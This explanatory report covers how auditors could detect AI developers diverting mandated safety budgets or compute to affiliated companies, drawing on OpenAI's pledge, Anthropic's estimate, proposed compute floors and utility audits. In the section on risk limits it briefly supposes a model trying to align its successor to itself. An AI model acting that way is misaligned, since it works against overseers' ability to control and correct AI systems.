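# Detecting misallocation of safety budgets to affiliated entities by AI developers

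## What misallocation through an affiliate means

A safety budget is money or computing time that a law, contract, licence or public promise reserves for work on making AI systems safer. A developer misallocates part of that budget when it charges the budget for resources that did not serve safety, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. This can happen inside a single company, but it is harder to detect when the developer spends the money with an affiliate, meaning a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. The developer can then show a real invoice and a real payment, even though the money has stayed with the same owners.

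The problem has become practical because several proposals would set a spending floor for safety, a minimum amount or share of resources that must go to it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites two. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants a minimum share of computing power for transparent safety research, and Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of the computing power it had then secured is the best-known voluntary version. Regulators can count dollars and machine hours, but neither unit measures safety. A developer can meet such a floor in full and get little safety work for it, and if it must spend the money anyway, its owners would prefer that the money go to another company they own.

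### Corporate groups and their accounts

A corporate group is a set of companies under common control, usually a parent and the subsidiaries it controls. Each company keeps its own books, and the companies regularly buy from and sell to each other. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 show this in an AI business. DeepMind Technologies Limited belongs to a British holding company and ultimately to Alphabet, Google's parent. Its turnover was £1,325 million, all of it paid by other Alphabet companies for research. Those companies also employ its workforce and charged it £1,012 million for staff and related costs. So nearly every large figure in these accounts is a price that one Alphabet company agreed with another.

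Nothing about that is improper, and the sums can be much larger. The Irish Times' *Google Ireland revenue rises on higher search use* (2026) reported that intercompany expenses had pushed administrative costs at Google's Irish subsidiary to €72.9 billion in 2025, on turnover of €95.1 billion. Accountants call the price one affiliate charges another a transfer price. They compare it with the arm's-length price, which is what unrelated parties would agree to for the same thing on the same terms.

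Investors in the parent company see none of these prices, because they normally read consolidated accounts, which present the whole group as one business. Accountants produce these accounts by adding the companies' figures together and removing the effects of dealings between them. *IFRS 10 Consolidated Financial Statements*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), lists the assets, liabilities, equity, income, expenses and cash flows within the group that accountants must remove in full. Suppose a developer has revenue *R* and pays an affiliate a price *p* for computing that costs the affiliate *k* to supply. The developer's profit is *R* − *p* and the affiliate's is *p* − *k*. The consolidated accounts show the sum, *R* − *k*, which is the same whatever the affiliate charges.

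This treatment makes sense because a group could otherwise inflate its sales by trading with itself. But an auditor of a safety budget needs to know *p*. The developer's own accounts, before consolidation, include it, but usually only as part of a total. DeepMind used an exemption in the British reporting rules that lets it leave out its dealings with fellow wholly owned subsidiaries. Its accounts therefore show that group companies paid £1,325 million for research, but not which companies paid or for what.

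Overhead is the cost that several activities share, such as rent, security, lawyers and data centre cooling. Accountants gather these costs into an overhead pool and divide it using an allocation base, such as staff hours or machine hours. The choice of base can affect the result more than anything else in the calculation. If the pool is $100 million and a safety team accounts for 10% of the machine hours and 25% of the staff hours, its share is $10 million by machine hours and $25 million by staff hours, and both calculations are correct. Inside a corporate group, the formula may also decide how much one company pays another. When Ernst & Young, DeepMind's auditor, assessed how fraud might occur, it considered the risk that managers would override the controls on payroll and administrative costs coming from other group companies, and it tested the recharge calculations. But its job was to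 judge whether the accounts were true and fair, so a clean opinion does not establish whether the money served a particular purpose.

The other term is the intercompany balance, which is what one company in a group owes another on a given date. Affiliates can leave these balances unpaid for years, whereas an unrelated supplier would press for payment. At the end of 2024, other Alphabet companies owed DeepMind £459 million, including cash in a group-wide pool, and DeepMind owed them £118 million. Some balances are not expected to be repaid at all. According to City AM's *OpenAI*, a report on the accounts of OpenAI's British subsidiary, the subsidiary had £42.2 million of current liabilities at the end of 2024, of which £39.8 million was debt to its American parent that it was not expected to repay.

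### The four-part test

An auditor who alleges misallocation through an affiliate has to show four things:

1. The developer had a duty to spend on safety, under a law, contract, licence or public promise.
2. It charged a particular resource, money or machine time, to that duty.
3. The resource went to an affiliate, or passed through one on its way to somebody else.
4. The developer received less safety work than the charge should have bought.

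An auditor can often settle the first three from the rule itself, the developer's spending report, the invoices and the ownership register. The fourth takes most of the effort. The shortfall is the amount charged minus the arm's-length value of the safety work received. If a developer charges $100 million for work that an unrelated laboratory would have done for $70 million, the shortfall is $30 million. If the work did nothing for safety, the shortfall is the whole $100 million, even if the price was fair for that work.

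American government auditors divide a finding in a similar way. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) lists the usual elements as criteria (the required state of affairs), condition (the actual one), cause and effect. The safety duty supplies the criteria, and the other three parts of the test describe the condition and effect. The test does not include cause, so misallocation by mistake still counts. An auditor will want to know why the shortfall arose, though, because the remedy depends on it.

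Suppose an affiliate employs 300 safety researchers who examine the developer's models before release and find flaws, which the developer fixes. The affiliate bills its costs plus a 10% margin, and independent laboratories charge the same for similar work. Without the fourth part, this would count as misallocation, because the duty exists, the developer charged the bill to it, and the money went to a company under the same control, which made a profit. The fourth part excludes this case because the developer got the safety work it paid for.

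Arrangements like this are ordinary. *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (2026), in the Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság, explains that OpenAI's London subsidiary sells research and other services to its American parent at cost plus a margin. The subsidiary had revenue of £293 million and a pre-tax profit of £31.7 million in 2025, while OpenAI as a whole had an operating loss of about $8 billion before non-cash items. A cost-plus formula produces this odd-looking combination of a profitable affiliate and a loss-making group without anyone inflating a bill.

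A reasonable objection to counting an affiliate's margin is that the owners keep it, so they give up only the cost of the work. On a $2.0 billion budget spent entirely with affiliates at cost plus 10%, that cost is about $1.8 billion. The people who write a spending floor can address this by counting affiliates' work at cost. If they have not, an auditor who disallows a fair margin is applying a rule that the floor doesn't contain. The developer could also avoid that rule by hiring an outside contractor at the same price, which would not improve safety.

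### What it is not

Plain underspending is the easiest case to distinguish from misallocation. A developer that must spend $2.0 billion on safety but spends and reports only $1.6 billion has broken its obligation, though every dollar it reported went to safety.

Waste is spending that is careless, extravagant or without adequate purpose. GAO's *Understanding Waste in Federal Programs* (2024) describes an agency that lost more than $35 million over several years to software fines and unused licences because it did not know what it had already bought or how often anyone used it. An AI developer's safety team would be similarly wasteful if it rented chips from an unrelated cloud company and left them idle, but nobody connected with the developer would gain. If the cloud company is an affiliate, the same arrangement meets all four parts of the test, and the auditor has to ask whether anybody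 ever intended to use the chips. GAO warns that waste can be a sign of possible fraud.

Honest misclassification is common in this field because the categories overlap. Gan points out that safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research, which makes models more able, and that legitimate safety research can also advance capability. For example, an engineer might record a training run as safety work when it mostly taught a model to follow long instructions. If the developer did the run on its own machines, the label is wrong but no affiliate is involved. If an affiliate did the run and billed for it, the test is met, and the right response is to correct the figure without accusing anyone.

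Fraud requires intent. GAO defines it as obtaining something of value through willful misrepresentation, and leaves courts and similar bodies to decide whether a given act qualifies. A clear example would be an affiliate that bills for fifty nonexistent researchers using timesheets its managers forged. Ernst & Young's report on DeepMind includes the usual auditors' warning that an audit is more likely to miss fraud than error, since fraud may involve forgery or collusion. Common ownership makes collusion easier because the same people may control both the seller's records and the buyer's records that would normally be used to check them.

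Finally, tunnelling harms investors. *Tunnelling* (Johnson, La Porta and colleagues, 2000) uses the word for controlling shareholders moving a firm's assets and profits out of it to benefit themselves, and examines when the law allows this. If an owner holds 60% of a developer and all of its chip supplier, then for every $100 the developer overpays the supplier, the owner loses $60 through the developer and gains $100 through the supplier. The developer's other shareholders lose the remaining $40. If the owner holds all of both companies, the loss and gain cancel out and there are no minority shareholders to harm, so there is no tunnelling. But the overpayment still counts toward the safety floor, so a wholly owned group can have a strong motive for misallocation even without a motive for tunnelling.

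A current case in the AI industry is close to this boundary. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk's best friend could make more than $100 billion*, reported that a subsidiary of the AI company xAI had agreed to pay close to $20 billion, over the terms of three leases, for chips and other hardware from Valor, the investment firm of Antonio Gracias. Gracias is a director of SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February 2026. Robert Willens, an accounting expert at Columbia Business School, told Roytburg that the payments could work as a "disguised dividend" if the terms are not arm's-length. He based this on SpaceX's stock-market filing, in which the company assures investors about the terms of its dealings with Tesla but not about those of the Valor leases. Valor is a related party, a wider accounting category that includes directors and their firms, rather than an affiliate. Roytburg describes no safety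 duty attached to the money, so even an inflated rent would not meet the first part of the test.

### The routes

Safety money or machine time can end up benefiting an affiliate in five ways:

- The affiliate charges an inflated price for research or machine time that it really does supply.
- The group shifts overhead, loading onto the safety budget shared costs that other activities caused.
- The developer pays an advance and books it as spent, while the affiliate holds the cash and does not do the work.
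- The affiliate carries out capability research and relabels it as safety research.
- Another company in the group uses machine time that the developer has charged to safety.

No single check catches all of these. A price comparison would miss a relabelled project that was fairly priced, and a review of the research would miss good work billed at twice the going rate. Misuse of machine time may leave no trace in the financial accounts, because the developer paid for the hours and the chips did run. Gan notes that Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. With a pool like that, only the job records show what a given hour was used for.

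### Developer D

Developer D is an invented company that trains large AI models and spends $10 billion a year on research and development. For comparison, RTTNews reported that OpenAI spent $19.18 billion in 2025, more than $10 billion of it linked to services from Microsoft, which is also an OpenAI investor. D must spend 20% of its research and development total on safety, and it reports spending exactly $2.0 billion. One owner controls D and two affiliates: C, which runs data centres, and S, which does research under contract.

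| What D charges to safety | Supplier | Amount | Share of the safety budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million accelerator-hours | Affiliate C | $1.2 billion | 60% |
| Contract research | Affiliate S | $500 million | 25% |
| Overhead | Shared costs | $300 million | 15% |
| Total | | $2.0 billion | 100% |

An accelerator-hour is one AI chip running for one hour, so D is paying C $4.00 per chip per hour for the equivalent of about 34,000 chips running continuously for a year. The invoices from C and S total $1.7 billion, or 85% of the safety budget, and for that part D's own report shows the duty, the charge and the transfer to an affiliate. Whether the overhead also involves a transfer to an affiliate depends on whose costs are in the pool.

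The floor stays at $2.0 billion even if an auditor later strikes out a charge, because nobody recalculates the 20% on the smaller total. Reporting the exact minimum is not evidence of wrongdoing, since many companies budget only what is required. But it leaves D no slack, so D would be in breach if a regulator disallowed a cost of any size, meaning it refused to count that cost toward the requirement.

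## What AI developers have promised and reported spending on safety

Developer D must spend 20% of its research and development total on safety, but no AI law in force appears to require real developers to reserve a share of their money or computing power for safety. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks but lets them decide how much to spend. An auditor therefore has only a pledge by OpenAI, a one-week estimate by Anthropic, and several unenacted proposals to test.

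No AI developer is publicly known to have charged its safety budget for money or computing time that went to an affiliate. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because finding a case would require comparing what a developer was obliged to spend on safety with what it charged to that budget, and developers have published almost nothing about either. OpenAI promised computing power for safety, but the complaint against it is that a safety team never received its share, which is closer to underspending.

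### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. The company promised that, over four years, it would devote to this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Less than a year later it disbanded the team, which by then had about 25 members. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount.

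Kahn relied on half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work. They said that OpenAI reset each team's computing budget every quarter, and that researchers could request extra "flex" capacity for new projects between resets. They also said that Superalignment's regular budget was far below 20% and that OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down its flex requests. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote when he resigned that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of the sources said that the team's difficulty getting computing power worsened after the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but one said that it had been there from the start.

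OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. It later said that the pledge covered safety work across the whole company over several years, so one team's allocation was the wrong measure. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's 2026 New Yorker profile of Altman reportedly put the actual share at 1–2%.

In its pledge, OpenAI left open what counted toward the 20%, what the 20% was a share of, and when it had to deliver it. Comparing 1–2% with 20% is therefore not enough to conclude that OpenAI missed its pledge by a factor of ten or more.

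The numerator could include only the Superalignment team's computing jobs or every safety-related computing job in the company. Under the broader definition, OpenAI could count tests of products before release and perhaps the filters that screen users' requests. It might then have reported a respectable figure without giving the Superalignment team any more computing power.

OpenAI's 20% pledge applied to the computing power it had "secured to date", which could mean only chips already running in July 2023 or also chips it had ordered. Either way, the amount was fixed on that date, while the company kept growing. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three. A figure of 1–2% is therefore hard to interpret without a date and a base. If it describes a time when OpenAI had twice its July 2023 capacity, it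 equals 2–4% of the capacity in the pledge.

How the promise was spread over its four years made the largest difference. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each year, 5% in each year, or 1–2% for three years with the bulk in the fourth. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power a year. In the first year it would have owed 20 units, 5 units, or as little as 1, depending on the reading. A first-year allocation of 2–4 units would be a gross breach on the first reading, a modest shortfall on the second, and enough on the third. The four years do not end until July 2027, so even an auditor with records of every computing job could not have proved a breach when the team closed.

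Kahn's account still identifies records that would help an auditor. A log of refused requests would show what a safety team was refused and by whom, while a spending report lists only what the team used. If a developer claims to have met its floor but its safety researchers cannot get machines, an auditor should ask who used the computing hours.

### Anthropic's 6% estimate

Anthropic has not promised to devote a particular share of its resources to safety, but it has published an estimate of the share it does devote. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) covers how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The company chose to measure computing power partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, according to a passage quoted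 by Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. However, the purpose of a computing job is harder to verify than the amount of computing power it uses.

Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in the week of July 13–20, 2026. News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. Soni, in the Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, described it as the safety share of research carried out by AI itself, as did Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), 12% was the share of all research computing that went to AI-driven research. Ghaffary, in the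 Bloomberg report *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that 6–12% of computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research.

The Reuters reading is very probably right. Three outlets give it, and Bloomberg's phrase about the type of research also fits, although "monitoring" is narrower than the safety work the others describe. Only EconoTimes gives the other version, and it published more than a month after the others. An auditor could check what the Reuters reading implies. If safety used 12% of the computing power for AI-driven research and 6% of the computing power for all research, AI-driven research used at most about half of the total, because 12% of half is already 6%. The remaining research must have had a safety share below 6%.

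Anthropic called its figures conservative because it counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work. How such mixed work is counted can determine whether a developer meets a spending floor. Suppose a fifth of the machine time that Developer D charged to safety, or 60 million accelerator-hours, served both purposes equally. At D's price of $4.00 an hour, Anthropic's rule would cut D's safety budget by $240 million to $1.76 billion, well under the floor. Counting half of each mixed hour would cut the budget by $120 million, and D would still miss the floor. D would meet it if the same work counted in full.

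A single week is also a small sample. If a large training run doubles the other research computing that week, a 6% safety share drops to about 3% even if safety researchers use as much computing as before. A developer that knew in advance which week it would report could raise its share by scheduling more of its safety jobs then. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, and it plans to publish the measurements regularly. However, a spending floor would need totals for the whole year.

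The 6% also covers only research, and the company's other main use of chips is serving customers. Gan concludes from Anthropic's 2026 share-offering filing that paying customers accounted for at most 27–38% of the company's spending on computing. If customers used that much and everything else was research, safety's share of all computing power would be roughly 4%. Gan bases the safety portion on the one-week research figure, not on a spending total from the filing.

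A spending total would be hard to produce because, according to the filing, Anthropic buys most of its computing power under multi-year commitments, made well before it uses the machines, and then moves a shared pool of capacity between uses. The company also warns investors that it may end up with leased or dedicated infrastructure poorly suited to its needs. Its accounts will look different depending on whether it charges the cost of such capacity to customers, capability research or safety. If it had to meet a minimum level of safety spending, it would be convenient to charge the cost to safety.

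Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists goals with dates, such as automated investigations of attacks by January 2027, but gives no budget for any of them. The company has publicly recorded its delays. In May 2026, it moved the first phase of its "moonshot" security projects from May 15 to September 30 because it wanted to put the resources into a broader security upgrade first. Outsiders can check whether Anthropic met these dates, but the roadmap contains no spending figures that anyone could inflate and no charges that an auditor could trace to an affiliate.

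People outside the companies have had to rely on cruder measures. *how much of ai labs research is safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines the share of safety work in what AI companies publish and finds a strong downward trend at Anthropic. But according to the post, the safety share of Anthropic's research may not have changed, and its product teams may just have become more vocal. Publication counts don't include prices or suppliers, so they cannot show whether safety money goes to affiliates.

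### The proposed floors

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which sets out ways for the US government to slow the development of the most capable models, contains the most detailed proposal for a safety minimum. One option would require each leading company to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for "transparent" safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. The customer minimum would let companies keep earning money while they slow down, and the safety minimum would direct some of the freed capacity to managing the risks.

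The group proposes transparency because it expects most projects to mix safety with capability research, and the company will always know more about them than a regulator does. Auditors would therefore check whether the company published its work, rather than judge whether each project was safety research. By default, the company would publish the results and code from everything it ran on the reserved machines, apart from approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's architecture. A company that used those machines for capability research would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

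The group notes that researchers might avoid using the company's real production code in safety experiments if they had to publish it, which would make the work less relevant. It therefore suggests starting the floor at about 5%, which would be tolerable even if companies effectively used all of it for capability. The government would then adjust the publication rules until they produced safety progress without much capability progress, and only after that raise the floor to around 25%. Even at 25%, the group assumes in its modelling that this safety work would advance capability as much as another 5% of the company's computing power, the same share the company would be allowed to use for capability openly.

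Publication would make it much harder for an affiliate to relabel capability research as safety work, since outsiders could read the results, but it wouldn't stop the affiliate from overcharging. A floor measured as a share of computing power partly solves that problem, because an inflated price doesn't create extra machine hours. If the floor were in dollars instead, affiliate C could double its price to $8.00, and Developer D could reach the same $1.2 billion with 150 million accelerator-hours instead of 300 million.

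A company could also meet the AI Futures Project's floor by donating computing power to outside AI safety nonprofits. If the nonprofit is independent, the developer would no longer choose the projects. If the developer's owner appoints the nonprofit's board, the computing power stays under the same control, so an auditor should check who runs the recipient even when the transfer is called a donation.

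In 2024, Bengio, Hinton and others urged that one third of the research and development budget go to safety. For Developer D, that would mean about $3.33 billion a year instead of $2.0 billion. The AI Futures Project's 25% is a share of all computing power, including what serves customers. A company that used half its computing power for capability research and a quarter for safety would meet both targets, because safety would get one third of the three quarters used for research.

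*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies publish audited reports of how they divide their computing power, at first through their SB 53 frameworks and later through a channel with real legal liability. Companies would then limit capability research. The version on the AI Futures Project's blog roughly estimates that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an AI-driven explosion in capability by a year. A cap would not require any safety work, because a company could use all the freed computing power to serve customers.

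The safety share in their example of a report depends heavily on definitions. In the example, 64% of computing power goes to capability research, 4% to other research, 4% to classifiers that screen for misuse, 19% to serving customers, 2% to serving customers in ways that feed back into training, and 7% to idle machines. If only the other research counts as safety, the safety share is 4% of all computing power, or about 6% of the computing power used for research. Counting the classifiers as well raises the share of all computing power to 8%. Charging the idle machines to safety instead would raise it from 4% to 11%, with no additional safety work.

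### What a fixed share would cost

Gan's model estimates what society would give up if an AI company devoted a larger share of its computing power to safety research. It follows one company through an 18-month "takeoff period", which begins when AI can fully automate coding and ends when AI outperforms top human experts. The starting allocation of computing power is 50% for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers.

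Extra safety computing can come from customers or from capability research. If it comes from customers, they lose services but new capabilities arrive on schedule. Gan assumes that the value of the services rises with the square root of the computing power behind them, so the first cuts hurt least. If customers' share falls from 45% to *i* and stays there, they lose this fraction of the services they would otherwise have received during the period:

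1 − √(*i* / 45%)

Safety research has diminishing returns too. Half of the learning at the starting share needs no dedicated computing power, for example what the company learns by studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share *s*. The speed of learning, relative to the starting point, is:

½ + ½ √(*s* / 5%)

The table applies these formulas with capability research held at 50%. The 5% and 14.8% rows are Gan's cases, and the other two rows express Developer D's floor and the one-third proposal as shares of all computing power.

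| Safety share of all computing power | Safety share of research computing | Left for customers | Services customers lose | Speed of safety learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (starting point) | 9% | 45% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 12.5% (like D's floor) | 20% | 37.5% | 8.7% | 1.29 |
| 14.8% (Gan's main case) | 23% | 35.2% | 11.5% | 1.36 |
| 25% (like the one-third proposal) | 33% | 25% | 25.5% | 1.62 |

So using five times as much computing for safety makes learning 62% faster but reduces customers' services by about a quarter. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the risk of losing control of AI. Gan takes a starting risk of 75% from the AI Futures Project's worked example. With more of the safety work done early and services reduced by 11.5%, that risk falls to 51%. If the starting risk is 25%, it falls to 14%. Gan presents these figures as consequences of the assumptions, not estimates of the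 actual risk.

Taking the computing power from capability research delays the frontier instead. Halving the research share in the model postpones the end of the period by 4.1 months. This gives safety researchers more time, but it also prolongs exposure to each generation of models and makes customers wait longer for better ones. Which source is cheaper depends largely on how many machines customers could use once capability research no longer needed them. In the baseline, taking computing power from customers is cheaper if they would end up with more than 63.5% of the total. Below that share, taking it from capability research is cheaper. A large enough research share can reverse the result. Gan calculates that a company whose accounts resemble Anthropic's, with at least 73% of computing spending going to uses other than serving paying customers, should take the extra safety computing from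 capability research.

For an auditor, the model's most important assumption is that nobody cheats. The regulator can see how the company uses its machines and can enforce the shares, and the company has no interests of its own. The formulas give a rough estimate of what cheating would do. Suppose a company reports the 12.5% safety share in the table, but a quarter of those hours serve an affiliate's other business. The real safety share is then about 9.4%, and learning runs at 1.18 times the starting speed instead of 1.29. More than a third of the improvement is lost, because the company would have devoted the first 5% of hours to safety without any floor. Customers still lose 8.7% of their services. If the affiliate used the hours for capability research, the danger would also arrive sooner.

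### Objections to fixed shares

A share of computing power is a poor measure of some kinds of safety work. Anthropic cautions that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on machines, Business Today reported. A minimum set in machine hours would favour projects that use many chips over small teams doing theoretical work, and a developer that fell short could make up the hours by rerunning large experiments that nobody needed. A minimum set in dollars would include salaries, but it would bring back the problem of prices between affiliates. A rule could set both minimums, but auditors would then have a second set of records to check.

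The boundary between safety and capability is a problem under either unit. Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capability as capability research, even if it also improves safety. This is stricter than Anthropic's treatment of evenly mixed work, and it would make it harder to relabel capability work as safety. But it could exclude much of the research a safety floor is supposed to encourage, if the AI Futures Project is right that most projects are mixed. Gan's results suggest that the overlap matters more than the rigidity of a fixed share. Among the rules tested, committing to a constant share before knowing how well safety research works has little downside unless the safety work also advances capability.

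A constant percentage is also poorly timed. Gan finds that safety should get more computing power relative to customers early in the period, because knowledge gained early reduces all the later risks. The AI Futures Project worries that a constant percentage limit on capability research gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. The group would rather have that time near the end, when the danger is greatest and AI systems can do more of the safety research themselves. Neither finding supports using the same percentage every year, and the two are compatible because the first concerns when to learn and the second concerns when to slow down.

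The AI Futures Project would ultimately prefer a limit on risk to a floor on spending. If a company caught a model trying to align its successor to itself, the useful response would be to withdraw the model. A risk limit would reward the company for doing so, while a quota of safety hours would not require it. The group concedes that a risk limit depends on assessors' judgment, which companies would try to influence and a hostile government could abuse. Shares of computing power are a cruder measure but apply to every company in the same way.

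The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes a conditional rule instead of a permanent one. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move resources from that research into safety work or into spreading the use of existing AI. This avoids taxing research that may be harmless. The date of the crossing would matter as much to an auditor as the amount spent, because a developer could delay invoices from its affiliates until the rule applied and then count old work toward it.

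## Spending floors in regulated industries and how they are audited

Auditors have never had an AI safety spending floor to test, but regulators in other industries have checked similar duties for years. California lets its gas and electricity companies charge customers for safety work, and auditors then compare what the companies spent with what was budgeted. US health insurers must spend at least 80% or 85% of their premiums, after certain deductions, on medical care and on improving its quality, so examiners compare their spending with their income.

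### Pacific Gas and Electric

Every few years, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), an investor-owned utility in California, asks the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to approve its planned spending in a proceeding called a general rate case. Customers' bills then cover the approved amount. If PG&E then spends less on maintenance than the commission assumed, the bills do not automatically fall, so shareholders can gain from the difference.

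On September 9, 2010, a PG&E gas transmission pipeline, a large pipe that carries gas between regions, exploded in San Bruno. The blast killed eight people, injured dozens and destroyed 38 homes. The commission hired a Kansas firm, Overland Consulting, to find out whether PG&E had spent its safety money on safety. According to KPBS (2013), Overland found that the company had diverted tens of millions of dollars from maintaining its transmission pipes. Overland later audited PG&E's spending on the smaller distribution lines that serve homes.

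In the distribution audit, Overland compared what the commission had authorised from 1999 through 2010 with what PG&E had spent. PG&E had spent less than the authorised amount, even counting more than $100 million of emergency repairs in the years around the explosion, according to Consumer Federation of California's *PG&E shorted gas-system safety, audit finds*. Claims Journal (2013) reported that Overland could not say exactly how PG&E had used the money instead, and that Overland blamed ineffective executive management. Comparing authorised and actual spending can show that money did not reach its purpose without showing where it went, so an auditor would have to trace the money further to prove misallocation through an affiliate.

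PG&E disputed some of the findings and replied that in recent years it had spent more on improvements than it received from customers. *Analysis of Actual Pipeline Expenditures*, by the consultancy Brattle, covers 12 years of operating and capital spending on gas transmission and storage and concludes that PG&E spent at least as much as its approved revenue allowed for. Brattle attributed the disagreement partly to differences in method and partly to deficiencies in the audit the commission's staff had relied on.

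Two consulting firms can disagree about whether a company spent its budget because they can calculate the budget differently. Suppose a commission approves $100 million for the first year and raises prices by 3% in each of the next two years to allow for inflation. The company spends $102 million every year, or $306 million in total. An auditor who compares this with three times the original $100 million finds that the company overspent by $6 million. An auditor who increases the budget along with prices gets $309.1 million and finds that the company underspent by $3.1 million. If the rule doesn't specify which budget to use, the company can defend the version that suits it.

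Definitions were also disputed in the San Bruno case. One party's brief, filed with the CPUC (2013), alleged that PG&E had delayed work by planning to redefine which of its pipes were transmission pipes. It also accused the company of pocketing money that customers had paid for a safe system. That accusation is closer to underspending than to misallocation through an affiliate, since the money would have stayed inside PG&E.

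CPUC's *Appendix A and B to Amended Brief* (2013) contains a July 2013 proposal to penalize PG&E by requiring its shareholders to pay for $2.25 billion of safety improvements to its gas system. The proposal argued that a fine payable to the state would do nothing for safety, and that $2.25 billion was only about half of what the system needed. Overland had suggested that a larger penalty could make the system less safe. But a penalty like this costs the company the full amount only if it would not otherwise have paid for the improvements.

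### California's accountability reports

The commission later made it routine to compare approved spending with actual spending. CPUC's *PG&E Spending Accountability Report*, which covers money approved in the 2014 rate case, explains that people contesting a utility's next funding request should know how it spent the money from the last one. The commission also used outside auditors for particular risks. Crowe (2021), for example, examined whether PG&E's spending on wildfire prevention complied with the funding in its rate case.

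PG&E now files a Risk Spending Accountability Report every year. For its safety, reliability and maintenance programmes, it reports the amount the commission authorised, the amount it spent and, where possible, the units of work it completed. The authorised amounts are called "imputed adopted" costs because the company derives them from the rate decision. PG&E must explain any operating programme whose spending differs from the authorised amount by more than $10 million, or by more than $5 million if that is also more than 20%. The dollar limits are twice as high for capital projects. PG&E must also explain any difference of more than 20% in the units of work.

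The commission's staff published their assessment of the latest report in CPUC's *2024 Pacific Gas and Electric Company Risk Spending Accountability Report Review* (2025). These are some of the figures:

| PG&E spending in 2024 | Authorised | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas distribution, operations | $552 million | $397 million | −28% |
| Gas distribution, capital | $953 million | $962 million | +1% |
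| Gas transmission and storage, operations | $583 million | $424 million | −27% |
| Gas transmission and storage, capital | $836 million | $756 million | −10% |
| Electric distribution, operations | $2,285 million | $2,589 million | +13% |
| Electric distribution, capital | $3,917 million | $5,271 million | +35% |
| All areas, including those not listed | $13,673 million | $15,772 million | +15% |

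PG&E would easily have met a floor on its total spending, because it spent $2.1 billion more than authorised. But it spent $385 million less than authorised on the four gas lines, 14 years after a gas explosion led to this scrutiny. A single floor for the whole company would have given nobody a reason to ask about that shortfall. The shortfall does not prove neglect, since the staff attributed many of the differences they examined to old forecasts, inflation and unforeseen work.

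The units of work matter for a similar reason. PG&E spent $252.2 million on replacing worn overhead equipment such as crossarms and transformers, 74% more than the authorised $144.9 million. Each unit cost $14,149 instead of the authorised $7,415, mainly because labour had become more expensive. Dividing the spending by the unit cost gives about 17,800 units, compared with about 19,500 in the authorised plan, so PG&E appears to have done about 9% less work than planned despite spending more. If an affiliate had supplied the labour, an auditor would also have wanted to know who set its price.

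Most of the staff's complaints were about how PG&E had read the reporting rules. PG&E had to state whether each programme was on course for completion, but it did so only for programmes that had underspent by enough to require an explanation. If it spent less than 5% of a programme's authorised amount, it had to mark the programme as cancelled or deferred, or explain why not. PG&E applied that test to the whole four-year rate period, while the staff wanted it applied to each year. Several departments, including information technology and power generation, reported no units of work because PG&E said their work did not come in units. Much AI safety research doesn't come in units either, so a developer could plausibly say the same.

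### The medical loss ratio

Congress took a different approach to health insurance in the Affordable Care Act of 2010. It made insurers spend a minimum share of their income on patients and return the shortfall if they do not. The share is called the medical loss ratio, because insurers regard the payment of a medical claim as a loss. eCFR's *Formula for calculating an issuer's medical loss ratio*, in the US government's online edition of its regulations, defines it in a way that simplifies to:

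ratio = (*C* + *Q*) / (*P* − *T*)

A health insurer's medical loss ratio is (*C* + *Q*) / (*P* − *T*), where *C* is its claims, *Q* is its spending on activities that improve the quality of care, *P* is its premium revenue, and *T* is its taxes and regulatory fees. The full formula also accounts for payments the government transfers between insurers with healthier and sicker customers, and gives small insurers an allowance for chance variation in claims. Insurers calculate the ratio separately for each state and type of customer, using three years of data. The minimum is generally 80% for individuals and small employers and 85% for large employers. If a large-employer insurer has $1 billion of premiums after taxes and fees and spends $810 million on care and quality, its ratio is 81%, four percentage points below the minimum, so it owes its customers about $40 million.

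Claims are fairly easy to define, but quality improvement could describe almost anything an insurer does. eCFR's *Activities that improve health care quality* therefore counts an activity only if the insurer designs it to improve health, directs it mainly at the people it insures, and bases it on medical evidence or recognised professional standards. The results must also be objectively measurable. Coordinating a patient's treatment can qualify, and so can planning a hospital discharge to avoid readmission.

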